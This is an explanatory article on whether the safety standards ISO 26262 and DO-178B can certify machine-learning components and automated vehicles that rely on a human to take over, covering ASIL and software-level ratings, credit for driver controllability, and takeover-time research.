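# Whether ISO 26262 and DO-178B can certify machine-learning components and autonomous systems that rely on human fallback

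## What the two standards require, and why they are said not to fit learned systems

ISO 26262 is a safety standard for the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles, and DO-178 is one for the software on board aircraft. Both date from a time when programmers wrote such software rule by rule and a driver or pilot sat at the controls. Manufacturers now want to install components that learn their behaviour from data, and to build vehicles that operate without a human for long stretches or altogether. Joseph Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award for his work on the automatic verification of hardware and software, argued in *System Design in the Era of IoT* (2018) that the two standards cannot apply to autonomous systems of this kind.

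### DO-178B and DO-178C

The industry bodies RTCA, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, publish the aviation standard jointly, so it is also called ED-12. Version B appeared in December 1992 and version C in December 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration recognised version C in its July 2013 circular, *Airborne Software Assurance*. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had put the same change out for comment in August 2012. Sifakis's paper refers to version B, which version C had replaced years earlier.

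AdaCore's *What is DO-178B?*, a guide from a company that sells tools for software developed to the standard, describes DO-178B as a set of objectives for each stage of the software's life, activities that achieve them, and documents that serve as evidence. The stages are planning, requirements, design, coding and integration, with verification alongside. One objective is that every requirement has a test. The developer writes tests from the requirements, runs them, and keeps the tests and results for the authority to inspect. The tests must also cover all the source code, to ensure that every part of it corresponds to a requirement.

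How much of this a developer must do depends on the harm an error could cause. Software levels run from A, for software such as fly-by-wire controls whose failure could prevent a safe landing, down to E, for passenger entertainment. DO-178B sets 66 objectives at Level A. Tests at Level C need only run every statement in the code, but at Level A they must also exercise each condition within a decision. Engineers determine the level through a safety analysis of the aircraft and its systems, which they carry out under other documents.

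AdaCore describes DO-178B as more a correctness standard than a safety standard. The developer shows that the software meets its requirements, and the analysis of the aircraft has to ensure that those requirements are the right ones. Because of this division of labour, everything in DO-178 depends on having requirements precise enough to check.

### ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the automotive standard, is the younger of the two. Van Eikema Hommes (2012), in *Assessment of the ISO 26262 Standard*, described it as an adaptation of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, and as the first comprehensive standard for such systems in road vehicles. The first edition, published in November 2011, applied to series-production passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg, according to its opening part, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2011). ISO withdrew that edition in December 2018 in favour of the second,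 which *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) still treats as the baseline for production vehicles. Work on revising Part 7, which covers production, operation and service, began in October 2024, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN.

ISO 26262 also grades its requirements. Engineers rate each hazardous event and use the ratings to assign an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the lowest, to D. Below A, ordinary quality management is enough. As *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* points out, the standard explicitly requires evidence for individual software components: a specification of their safety requirements, verification of each unit and of the integrated software, and tests of the software embedded in its hardware.

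The 2011 edition of ISO 26262 addresses hazards that arise from malfunctioning behaviour, but not a system's nominal performance, meaning how well it does its job when nothing is broken. This limit matters a great deal for learned systems. A car's camera, processor and program can all work exactly as built and the car can still fail to recognise a pedestrian at dusk, which engineers call a functional insufficiency. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by mostly French aerospace, rail and car engineers, reports that the people revising ISO 26262 between 2016 and 2018 saw the gap and that a separate working group then wrote a companion standard to fill it.

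ISO 26262 recommends a development process called the V model, according to *Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2019), a set of conference slides. On the left arm of the V, engineers break the requirements for the whole vehicle down into requirements for systems and then for components, which they build at the bottom. On the right arm, they assemble the pieces and test them, moving back up to the whole vehicle. DO-178B does not dictate a particular development process, according to AdaCore, but its sequence from requirements to code to requirements-based tests fits the same shape.

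Sifakis considers the V model unrealistic even for conventional systems. He argues that nobody knows all the requirements at the outset, and that engineers seldom design from scratch because they usually modify existing systems and reuse components. He also objects that requirements on the whole system do not divide cleanly into properties of its parts, and that the model postpones most checking until the implementation is complete. He is nearly as critical of the Agile methods that replaced the V model in ordinary software, and thinks their main merit is their criticism of it.

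### Four meanings of certification

People say that a product "is certified" under both standards, and they can mean quite different things.

In aviation, certification usually means type certification, an authority's approval of an aircraft's design. Delseny and colleagues describe how DO-178 fits into this process for large aeroplanes. The European specification CS-25 sets airworthiness objectives for the systems on board, two industry documents, ARP4754A and ARP4761, recommend practices for developing those systems and assessing their safety, and DO-178C covers the software inside them. The law does not require developers to use DO-178C. The FAA's current circular, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), describes this route as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing compliance, though a developer who takes it must follow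 it in all applicable respects. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) permits an alternative if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety and the agency approves it for the product in question. A developer whose software cannot satisfy DO-178 may therefore propose another method, but must persuade the authority to accept it.

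Vehicle type approval is also an official act, and a new model must conform to national and international rules before it goes on the market. ISO 26262 is less closely tied to this approval than DO-178 is to aircraft approval. Delseny and colleagues class ISO 26262 among the industrial standards that manufacturers adopt voluntarily, at least for the commercial advantages, and they state that there is no certification for car equipment.

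A manufacturer may also declare that its own vehicle meets the rules, and it can cite its use of ISO 26262 in support. Sifakis complains that robotic cars are "self-certified" in this way, under guidelines from the authorities, while even a toaster needs certification by an independent laboratory. His complaint fits the United States, where the law leaves the declaration to the manufacturer, better than it fits countries with type approval.

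Finally, a private assessor can issue a certificate of conformity. This comes closest to the definition of certification that *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) adopts: a third party's written assurance that a product, process or service conforms to specified requirements. Inspection companies issue these certificates for ISO 26262, and suppliers show them to customers, but they do not license anyone to sell a car. For DO-178, the aviation authority makes the decision that counts. Tambon and colleagues reviewed 217 research papers from 2015 to 2020 and concluded that no method yet existed for certifying machine-learning software in this sense. Newer standards have appeared since, including ISO/PAS 8800 for artificial intelligence in vehicles.

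In most of these settings, the assessor judges the product largely by how it was developed. Delseny and colleagues call this process-based certification, in which the authority accepts the developer's completion of a prescribed process as assurance that the product complies.

### Learned components and the human's share of the driving

A machine-learning component is software whose behaviour comes from a model trained on data, whereas a conventional component follows rules that a programmer wrote. To build one that recognises pedestrians, engineers collect images *x*ᵢ and give each a label *u*ᵢ, "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". They choose a family of functions *h*_θ whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers θ. A training procedure then changes θ to reduce the mismatch between *h*_θ(*x*ᵢ) and *u*ᵢ over the whole collection. Nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like. Tambon and colleagues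 describe this as a change from deduction to induction, and conclude that a specification, which used to cover only the code, must now also cover the data and the learning process.

The trained function is always an approximation, and Delseny and colleagues identify three sources of error. The chosen family may not contain the ideal function, the training images are only a sample of what the camera will capture, and the training procedure may not find the best available values of θ. They analysed only components that learn from labelled examples and finish learning before the system enters service, which they considered a reasonable first step towards certification.

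Learning and autonomy are separate. An emergency braking system may use a trained model to interpret camera images while a human does all the driving. The car industry uses six levels, defined by the engineering association SAE International, to describe how much of the driving the human still does. The table follows the accounts given by Sifakis and by Delseny and colleagues.

| Level | What the automation does | What the human does |
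|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Drives |
| 1 | Assists, as cruise control does | Keeps full awareness and control, and full responsibility |
| 2 | Manages speed and steering in certain conditions, such as on a motorway | Stays responsible and able to take back control at any moment |
| 3 | Drives and watches the surroundings while engaged | May stop watching, but must answer a takeover request within a set time |
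| 4 | Drives within limited areas or circumstances | Need not monitor the driving within those limits |
| 5 | Drives everywhere | Nothing; a steering wheel is optional |

Up to Level 3, then, the design includes human fallback, meaning that someone has to take control when the automation fails or reaches its limits. The scale doesn't cover aircraft, but they rely on people in a similar way. Automation can already fly a modern aircraft through almost every phase of flight, but Delseny and colleagues still describe the pilot as the first decision-maker on board and the last resort when something abnormal happens.

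### Sifakis's argument

In the closing discussion of his paper, Sifakis writes that the "stringent predictability requirements" of ISO 26262 and DO-178B "preclude their application to IoT autonomous systems". He is referring to the industrial Internet of Things, where vehicles, power grids and factories coordinate in fast loops and people intervene only from outside. He grants that the standards, though they cannot guarantee bug-free software, allow an assessor to check the quality of the development process. They also provide guarantees, based on models of the system, that it can cope with the mishaps engineers can predict.

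Sifakis uses "predictability" to mean the degree to which one can assert a system's properties in advance. It depends on how faithful a model engineers can build and how much they can learn from it with a realistic amount of computing. His example is worst-case execution time, the longest that a program can take on a given processor. Engineers must simplify both when they model the program and processor together and when they analyse that model. Both simplifications err on the safe side, so the resulting bound is sound, but on a sophisticated processor it can be too loose to be of practical use, even though the analysis doesn't have to account for surrounding traffic.

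Sifakis's argument rests on three claims, which he makes in different parts of the paper. One is that safety standards generally require conclusive evidence that the system can cope with any type of critical mishap. In the 2019 slides, he compares this to using physics to establish that a bridge will stand for a century. For software, he expects such evidence from verification, an exhaustive check of a model against a precisely stated property. This is hard to do for autonomous vehicles. The automated methods need a model of the entire system, because nobody has found a practical way to verify the parts separately and infer that the whole is correct. The number of potentially critical events grows rapidly as the system becomes more complex and more open to its surroundings. The properties are also hard to state precisely. Sifakis reproduces 28 skills that the California PATH project proposed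 for self-driving cars, including obeying citizens who direct traffic after a crash. Verifying that one skill would require translating it into physical quantities, discrete events and the geometry of the scene. Learned components add another difficulty because they are not developed from requirements. A component that distinguishes dogs from cats is trained on many pictures of each, without a specification of how they differ, so there is nothing to check the finished component against.

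Another claim is that autonomy removes the human operators on whom designers rely. Sifakis defines autonomy as the capacity to achieve goals without human intervention while adapting to a changing environment. He says that designers of automated critical systems now analyse all the potentially dangerous situations, identify those the system can handle, and leave the rest to human operators. He presents this as the state of the art in design and does not attribute it to either standard by name. At Levels 4 and 5, no driver is ready to take over in the situations the system cannot handle. At Level 3, a driver is available but passive, and must suddenly take over. Sifakis thought the 2018 accident in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian showed the trouble with that arrangement.

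His remaining claim is that the standards require developers to fully establish a product's trustworthiness at design time and allow no modification once it is on the market. He gives aircraft as the typical case. The certificate covers a fixed product, including its hardware, so aircraft makers buy and store enough microprocessors for an estimated 50 years of production. By his account, Tesla breaks such rules when it customises cars through monthly software updates. He also doubts that developers could ever fully establish a car's trustworthiness at design time. Even if a car needed no more automation than an aircraft, it would operate in surroundings so open that nobody could list the bad situations beforehand.

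Sifakis therefore proposes giving up the design-time guarantee but keeping the rigour. Designers would still prove in advance whatever they can predict, and controllers would handle the rest by monitoring the running system and steering it out of trouble. He calls a system correct if it is always in either a trustworthy state or a flawed but non-fatal state from which it is sure to recover in time. By the time he wrote *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* with David Harel, he favoured a hybrid of model-based and learned design, on the grounds that complexity defeats the traditional methods and end-to-end machine learning is not trustworthy enough.

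Only part of this argument is about machine learning. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, maintain that many of the challenges would remain even if researchers solved every open problem of learned components, or if engineers went back to conventional programming throughout, because next-generation systems will meet conditions nobody could foresee during development. The claims about the missing human and about design time would still apply to a self-driving car with hand-written rules. Only the demand for conclusive evidence would apply to a trained model that reads runway markings for an attentive crew and never changes after approval.

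## Setting the safety level, and the credit given for a driver or crew

An assessor working to either standard first decides how much rigour a component needs. Both industries require less when a human could step in and prevent the harm a failure would cause. For cars, a separate score called controllability accounts for this.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

Part 3 of ISO 26262 sets out the procedure, called hazard analysis and risk assessment. Engineers describe what the system does for the whole vehicle, list the ways it could malfunction, and pair each malfunction with the situations in which it could occur. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, combined speeds, road types, manoeuvres and the presence of pedestrians into 48 situations for a study of automated lane centring. If a pairing could hurt someone, engineers call it a hazardous event and score it on three scales.

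| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simple: 99% or more avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normal: 90% or more avoid harm |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible: fewer than 90% avoid harm |
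| 4 | (no such class) | High probability | (no such class) |

Exposure measures how often the vehicle is in the situation, regardless of how often the component fails. Controllability covers the driver and anyone else who could avoid the harm, such as a pedestrian or another driver. The controllability percentages come from an annex to Part 3. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* quotes the annex's figure for C2, and *Agonising Over ASILS* (Ellims and Monkhouse, 2018) gives the one for C3.

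Engineers then look up the three scores in a table. A score of zero on any scale means that the event gets no ASIL.

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
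| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

A hazard takes the highest ASIL it receives in any situation. Engineers turn the hazard into a safety goal, such as preventing the unexpected loss of lane centring, and the requirements they derive from that goal inherit its ASIL.

Suppose a fault in a driver-assistance system applies the brakes fully while the car is travelling in motorway traffic. The car behind may hit it at high speed and kill someone, so severity is S3. Many cars spend more than a tenth of their operating time on fast roads, the threshold NHTSA used for E4, so exposure is E4. If fewer than 90% of the people involved could avoid the collision, controllability is C3 and the table gives ASIL D. Now suppose the engineers limit how hard and how long the system can brake, and can show that at least 90% would avoid harm. Controllability becomes C2 and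 the result is ASIL C. If they can show 99%, controllability becomes C1 and the result is ASIL B. In this example, most of the credit is given for the drivers behind, who have to stop or swerve.

Lowering a safety goal from ASIL D to B raises the limit on dangerous random hardware failures from 10 to 100 per billion hours, according to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018). The limit for C is also 100. Software has no such limit, but the ASIL determines which development and testing methods the standard recommends, and how strongly. In rarer situations, credit for human control can remove the ASIL altogether. A potentially fatal event at exposure level E2 is ASIL B if people can't control it and QM (no ASIL) if 99% of them can. NHTSA stresses that such a low rating does not make the hazard less severe.

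Schildbach also gives the shortcut of adding the three numbers. A total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B, 7 means A, and anything lower means QM. The sum reproduces every cell of the table but has no physical meaning, because the numbers are only labels for ordered classes. Moving from C2 to C1 cuts the permitted share of people who fail from 10% to 1%, but no such ratio separates a severe injury from a fatal one.

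### How well engineers can judge controllability

Ellims and Monkhouse, who were developing electric motors that fit inside a car's wheels, identify controllability as the main means of influencing the risk of a failure. They argue that in a given situation, the speeds and geometry of the collision largely determine severity, and that engineers can count exposure but not change it. But controllability is hard to establish. In the research they collected, drivers' braking reaction times ranged from 0.32 seconds to more than 4 seconds, and some drivers braked too little or released the pedal. Responses within half a second are close to reflexes, and people generally have a suitable reflex only for disturbances they have met before.

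A failure in one wheel motor happens to produce a disturbance that drivers already know. It pulls the car to one side, much as a gust of wind does, and they correct the steering almost automatically. Ellims and Monkhouse injected faults into a test car in 89 runs and found reaction times consistent with a reflex. They also estimated how large a fault was tolerable. At a torque of 600 newton-metres, the car turned about as sharply as an earlier study of steering errors had found acceptable.

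Such tests are valuable, but they fall well short of establishing a percentage for all drivers. If every driver in a random sample succeeds, the sample must include 29 drivers to show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of drivers would succeed, and 299 to show the same for 99%. Repeated runs by the same few drivers do not count towards those totals.

In practice, the industry relies heavily on expert judgement. Monkhouse (2022), in *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes*, traces the automotive idea of controllability to the European DRIVE projects of the early 1990s, which linked five degrees of controllability to levels of rigour. A later project, CAST, tested the underlying assumptions in vehicle simulations, and the results correlated with desk-based assessments. She considers subjective ratings workable in a mature industry whose products evolved slowly and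 whose controls stayed much the same for a century. Engineers could reasonably predict what a driver would do if the engine delivered too much power, and could set limits accordingly. In one of her examples, acceleration must not exceed what the driver asked for by more than 1.5 m/s² for longer than a second.

The other two scales, severity and exposure, are also open to interpretation. Ellims and Monkhouse point out that the standard doesn't make clear whether severity means the worst conceivable outcome or the outcome accident statistics predict. One method in its annex reserves S3 for accidents with more than a 10% chance of critical or untreatable injuries, and in the British data they cite, accidents as a whole fall below that threshold. They also warn against "salami slicing", in which engineers divide situations so finely that each becomes rare enough for a lower ASIL. SAE's *Considerations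 for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023) offers a method and example results to make ratings more consistent, but it covers only collision hazards from systems that control a vehicle's motion.

Ellims and Monkhouse think the industry worries too much about the ASIL rating. A rigorous process helps engineers find errors only if they know what an error looks like, and the ASIL hardly matters if the safety goal it is attached to is wrong. This objection applies especially to a machine-learning component, whose developers may have no specification that defines an error.

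### Crew credit in aviation

Aircraft engineers classify each failure condition by its effects on the aircraft, the occupants and the crew, and the class determines the software level. They do not score controllability separately, but Monkhouse notes that the failure categories in DO-178C take account of "the flight crew's ability to cope". The table shows the part of each definition that concerns the crew.

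| Failure condition | What the crew can still manage | Software level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | No continued safe flight and landing | A |
| Hazardous | So much work or distress that nobody can rely on them to do their tasks accurately or completely | B |
| Major | They can cope, with significantly more work or less efficiency | C |
| Minor | The actions they must take are well within their capabilities | D |
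| No safety effect | No extra work | E |

The definitions also cover safety margins and injuries, so a capable crew does not make every failure minor. Still, credit for the crew can lower the software level considerably. Suppose a fault disconnects the autopilot in cruise. If an alarm sounds and the pilots fly by hand, engineers might class the failure as minor and the software as Level D. If the fault occurred when hand-flying would overload the pilots, the failure could be classed as hazardous and the software as Level B. Under DO-178B, this would raise the number of objectives from 28 to 65, one fewer than at Level A.

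Relying on people to handle a failure is more justified in an airliner than in a car, because airline pilots are trained professionals who rehearse failures, while Schildbach describes the driver assumed in the automotive score as an average person with standard driving lessons. But the assumption fails in the same way when nobody is on board. A failure that was minor because the pilots would take over may be catastrophic in an aircraft without them, unless a remote pilot or another system can take over instead. DO-178 could stay as it is, but engineers would have to redo the aircraft's safety analysis, and the software level would rise to match the failure's new class.

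The American military standard MIL-STD-882C dealt with this more directly. Monkhouse describes its scale of software control categories, which starts with software that has full autonomous control and allows no intervention. A category further down the scale covers software that only displays information on which an operator must act immediately.

### Removing the driver

The ISO 26262 method still works without a driver because its C3 rating covers hazards that nobody can control. Schildbach expects the controllability rating generally to rise to C3 from automation Level 3 upwards, giving safety goals high ASILs. NHTSA found no clear guidance in the 2011 edition on how to assess controllability for automated vehicles, especially at Levels 4 and 5. It adopted C3 for those levels because some designs have no steering wheel or pedals and no rule requires manufacturers to install another system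 that could take over.

Its lane-centring study shows how much an engaged driver lowers the required safety level. The analysts identified five hazards: too little steering correction, too much steering correction, unexpected loss of the function, a muddled transfer of control, and interference with other systems. With an engaged driver at Level 1 or 2, four of the five received ASIL B. At Level 3 and above, the same four received ASIL D, although at Levels 4 and 5 the rating for the transfer of control applies only if a human can resume driving.

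The analysts also rated Level 2 with a driver who had stopped paying attention, because they considered this misuse foreseeable and doubted that such a driver could always take over in time. They again rated all four D. The lower rating at Level 2 therefore depends on a design that keeps the driver engaged, and a warning in the owner's manual is not enough.

The exception was too much steering correction, which received ASIL D even at Level 1. For this hazard, the analysts assumed no limit on how forcefully the system could steer. Some real designs limit the steering torque, for example to 3 newton-metres, so that the driver can overpower the system. Engineers can therefore claim credit for the driver by restricting the automation, but this also limits which bends it can manage.

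Raising the controllability score to C3 does not fully capture the effect of removing the driver. C3 covers every hazard that fewer than 90% of people could avoid, so a fault that 89% of drivers would have handled is in the same class as one that nobody could handle. If that fault was also rated S3 and E4, it was already at ASIL D, the highest grade. Removing the driver may raise the share of these events that end in harm from 11% to 100%, but the ASIL stays the same.

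The driver also matters after the system detects a fault. Schildbach and Monkhouse observe that conventional car systems usually become safe by switching themselves off. This works for lane centring if someone is holding the wheel. An automated vehicle has to keep steering and braking until it has stopped somewhere safe, so it needs equipment that keeps working after a failure.

### Ratings that assumed a driver

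A manufacturer could rate all its new automation at C3 and still overlook the credit given for a driver in the safety ratings of the car's other parts. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) describe this problem in *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, an excerpt from their conference paper *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*. Automated vehicles often start as ordinary ones, with brakes, lights and steering that suppliers have already assessed under ISO 26262. Those assessments assumed that a competent human could compensate for some of the failures, so the suppliers may have developed the parts to a lower ASIL. Each part's certificate is still accurate under that assumption, but the assumption is false in the new vehicle.

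For example, when brake assistance fails, the brakes still work if the driver presses the pedal much harder. Suppose the supplier judged that 90% of drivers would manage this and rated the loss of assistance S3, E4 and C2, which gives ASIL C. If the automation cannot produce the extra force, the correct score is C3 and the part should have been developed to ASIL D.

Koopman and colleagues list other interventions that they had noted or experienced themselves. Drivers keep a car under control after a tyre bursts, find their way after debris has wrecked the windscreen, pump the brakes manually when the anti-lock system times out on a slippery surface, and stop by starlight after the headlights fail at speed. The researchers found that people disagree about which of these abilities an automated vehicle obviously needs.

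Engineers may also assume that one system works when they set the ASIL for another. NHTSA explains that an unintended swerve may receive a lower ASIL when engineers assess the brakes than when they assess the steering, because they assume for the brakes that the driver can correct the swerve with fully working steering. In an automated car, software has to make the correction, and the failure of a shared power supply or computer could disable that software and the brakes at the same time.

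One remedy is to reassess the ordinary parts at C3, which is the most straightforward approach within ISO 26262 but can be expensive. An ASIL prescribes how engineers develop a part, so a supplier cannot turn an existing ASIL B brake into an ASIL D brake by testing it again. The manufacturer may need a new part, or may be able to split the requirement between independent, redundant parts. In its synthesis of its lane-centring, steering and braking studies, NHTSA adds that automation also places requirements on the basic equipment. If a single electronic fault makes the steering revert to manual control, that steering may be unsuitable for automation that has to keep driving while it hands control back.

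Another approach is to recover the old assumptions and check each one against what the automation can do. Koopman and colleagues consider this necessary for a thorough safety argument, whether the engineers obtain the original analysis or reconstruct it. A car maker that designs its own automation may have the documents. A company that sells an automation kit for someone else's vehicle may not, and could have to guess which failures its product must handle.

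Koopman and colleagues recommend that engineers at such a company both analyse the vehicle's components systematically to see how the automation would react to each malfunction, and treat defects reported on comparable production cars as credible, since they have already occurred. These defects include a drivetrain that reported the opposite of its true direction of travel, significant brake lag, and uncommanded acceleration. Even then, they expect it to be difficult to determine by analysis whether the vehicle itself will adequately contain the worst malfunctions.

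The manufacturer can also give the automation the abilities that the human had, which leaves the old ratings valid. The automation would need an actuator strong enough to brake without assistance, a way to recognise a burst tyre and control the car, and sensors that work without headlights. Each ability becomes a separate safety requirement that engineers have to test in conditions that are rare and sometimes dangerous to reproduce. If a learned component provides the ability, they also have to verify that component. Engineers may also need to reassess severity and exposure, because people may use an automated vehicle differently from a private car.

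Sifakis's claim that autonomy removes the human on whom designers rely is therefore right about the ratings, even for parts that contain no machine learning. ISO 26262 can still be applied at this stage, because it lets engineers withdraw the credit for a driver, and the remedies are ordinary, if costly, engineering. The practical danger is that nobody notices that the ratings included this credit.

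### Perception faults in components rated QM

Driver credit can also leave a learned component with a QM rating, which puts it outside the ASIL scheme. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm argue that engineers often take a QM rating to mean that a component poses no safety-critical hazard. Their detailed example is a Level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable motorways.

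The feature depends on low-level perception, the software that extracts lane markings, objects and other basic information from sensor data. In one scenario, a car is travelling on a road that runs close to a motorway and resembles one. The perception software wrongly places the car on the motorway, and the feature offers hands-off driving. The driver accepts, the system calculates a wrong path, and the car leaves its lane and hits something.

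Under ISO 26262, the team treated this as unintended activation and scored it S2, E2 and C2, which gives QM. They recorded it as not relevant to safety, reasoning that the driver is responsible for activating the feature only where it is safe. They then assessed it under ISO 21448, the companion standard for functional insufficiencies, which uses severity and controllability, but not exposure, to decide whether a hazard needs further study. Both scores were above zero, so the team had to assess the remaining risk.

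The QM rating is fragile even within ISO 26262. The paper itself says that drivers may not know when the feature is safe to use. If fewer than 90% of drivers would notice the mistake and recover, controllability becomes C3 and the rating rises to ASIL A. The rating would also rise to ASIL A if the situation were common enough for E3.

The case shows that a component can be QM under one standard and still need a safety assessment under the other. It does not show how often such components cause harm. The team did not test a trained model or measure the risk, but assumed for the example that the risk exceeded the acceptable limit. They also wrongly state that no ASIL can arise where either severity or controllability is in class 1. The ASIL table they reproduce gives ASIL B for S3, E4 and C1.

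They used that assumption to derive example requirements for the perception software, including several independent types of sensor and no more than one false classification in ten hours of driving. At 100 km/h, that allows one error every 1,000 km. They mention one undesired event per million kilometres as a possible target for the whole feature, so about 999 of every 1,000 such errors would have to end harmlessly. The driver, with both hands off the wheel, would presumably provide some of that protection.

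A higher ASIL would not have covered perception failures that occur without an electronic malfunction, such as those in poor light. NHTSA's lane-centring study gave ASIL D to most of its hazards but excluded these failures.

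## Testing whether a person can take over in time

The direct way to support a controllability rating is to put drivers in the situation and count how many succeed. If a share *p* of all drivers would succeed, the chance that *n* drivers chosen at random all succeed is *p*ⁿ. After a test in which nobody fails, engineers can claim with confidence 1 − *p*ⁿ that at least a share *p* would succeed. For 95% confidence, *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln *p*, which gives the samples of 29 drivers for C2 (90%) and 299 for C1 (99%).

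### The size of an acceptable test

In ISO 26262, controllability class C2 requires that at least 90% of drivers can avoid harm. To support a C2 rating, the standard's guidance accepts 20 valid test results per scenario with no failures. Twenty successes in a row show that about 86% of drivers can avoid harm at 95% confidence, or 90% at only 88% confidence. The guidance treats 85% as sufficient, despite the 90% threshold.

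The guidance relies on European car makers' code for driver-assistance systems. ACEA's *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation of ADAS* (2009) lists three ways to give final proof of controllability: a panel of experts from several disciplines, a test on drivers who don't know what is coming, or a direct recommendation from the team that developed the system. C1 is the strongest claim about drivers, but it tends to be tested least, because the code describes a statistical test for it as too much effort and engineers commonly use expert judgement to decide between C1 and C2.

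This leniency exists because strict tests reject many good designs. If 99% of drivers can cope with a fault, a test of 29 drivers still has a one-in-four chance of including someone who can't. A design that 99.9% of drivers can handle has about the same chance of failing a test of 299. A test that allows one failure needs 46 drivers to show that 90% can cope. Engineers may also have to repeat the whole test when they change how the system behaves.

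The formula assumes that the participants are a random sample of the people who will use the car, which they rarely are. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), an experiment on automation that fails without warning, recruited 48 drivers aged 23 to 42. All had held a licence for at least two years, had driven at least 5,000 km in the past year, and owned or were familiar with a car with driving automation. If 48 drivers like these all coped with a fault, the formula would support a share of about 94% for similar drivers, but not for pensioners or new drivers.

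ISO 26262 also assumes that the driver is fit to drive. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) points out that the controllability classes assume an attentive driver. Volunteers who know they are in an experiment are probably attentive, but their results may not hold for someone who has supervised a reliable car for an hour.

### What takeover experiments have found

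In a typical takeover experiment, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator while the automation drives. The volunteer may watch a film, use a phone or do nothing. The system then issues a takeover request, or a hazard appears without one, and the researchers measure the takeover time, which is how long the volunteer takes to brake, steer or press a button. The time budget is how long the car has before it hits the obstacle or reaches the limit of what the automation can do.

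*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies, covering 4,556 participants. The studies supplied 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The researchers compared pairs of conditions within the same study to find out what made drivers faster or slower.

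| Comparison | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, compared with not holding one | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and without a task | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic, compared with none | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with hands free, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
| Long time budget, compared with a short one | +1.35 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
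| Takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Audible request, compared with a visual one only | −1.41 s |

The results for closed eyes, traffic and audible requests come from only a few studies each. Because the time budget affects takeover time, a long takeover time does not necessarily mean that the driver was unable to act sooner. In the study with the 19.8-second average, participants had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues therefore want researchers to distinguish drivers' ability to take over from their motivation.

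Drivers were a second faster at their second takeover, so an experiment that gives each participant many takeovers will probably underestimate how long drivers take on the road, where they may need to take over only once in months. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, a 2022 simulator study, 30 people faced 18 scenarios, and their mean reaction time was 3.12 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.62. That spread is small, but the participants had many chances to learn what the experiment required.

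To claim 99% controllability, engineers also need to know how long the slowest driver in a hundred takes, and they can learn little about that from a mean. Martens and Zhang (2020) warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a presentation of the combined results, that individual participants could have taken much longer than the averages and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and report that takeover times typically have a long tail of slow responses. They conclude that a time budget designed around the mean risks leaving slower drivers too little time.

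Almost all of this evidence comes from simulators. Only five of the 129 studies in the 2019 analysis used a real car. Liang and colleagues cite records of 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, whose mean takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. They caution that times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

Tests with real cars are also difficult, because researchers can't let participants crash. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, tested two Level 2 car models on a closed track, recreating a bend and a stationary obstacle from two real accidents. They concluded that a driver needs at least 4.12 seconds to take over braking and 1.87 seconds to take over steering. Those figures can't serve as minimums for the public, because the team used two young, experienced drivers, briefed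 them beforehand, and ran each scenario three times.

The more useful result is that neither car issued a takeover prompt in any run. Some runs produced other warnings, which the researchers had to treat as takeover requests. In the scenario with an accident behind a bend, the car had steered itself onto an exit ramp without slowing down, and the assistance then switched off without warning. The driver swerved just before the car hit the guardrail. Most experiments measure how people respond to a clear request, which these drivers never received.

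### Regaining awareness of the situation

A driver who has touched the controls may not yet understand what is happening on the road. Liang and colleagues define takeover time as ending at the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually detect as a steering wheel turn of more than two degrees or a brake pedal movement of more than 10% of its travel. A driver who quickly steers into an occupied lane therefore has a short takeover time.

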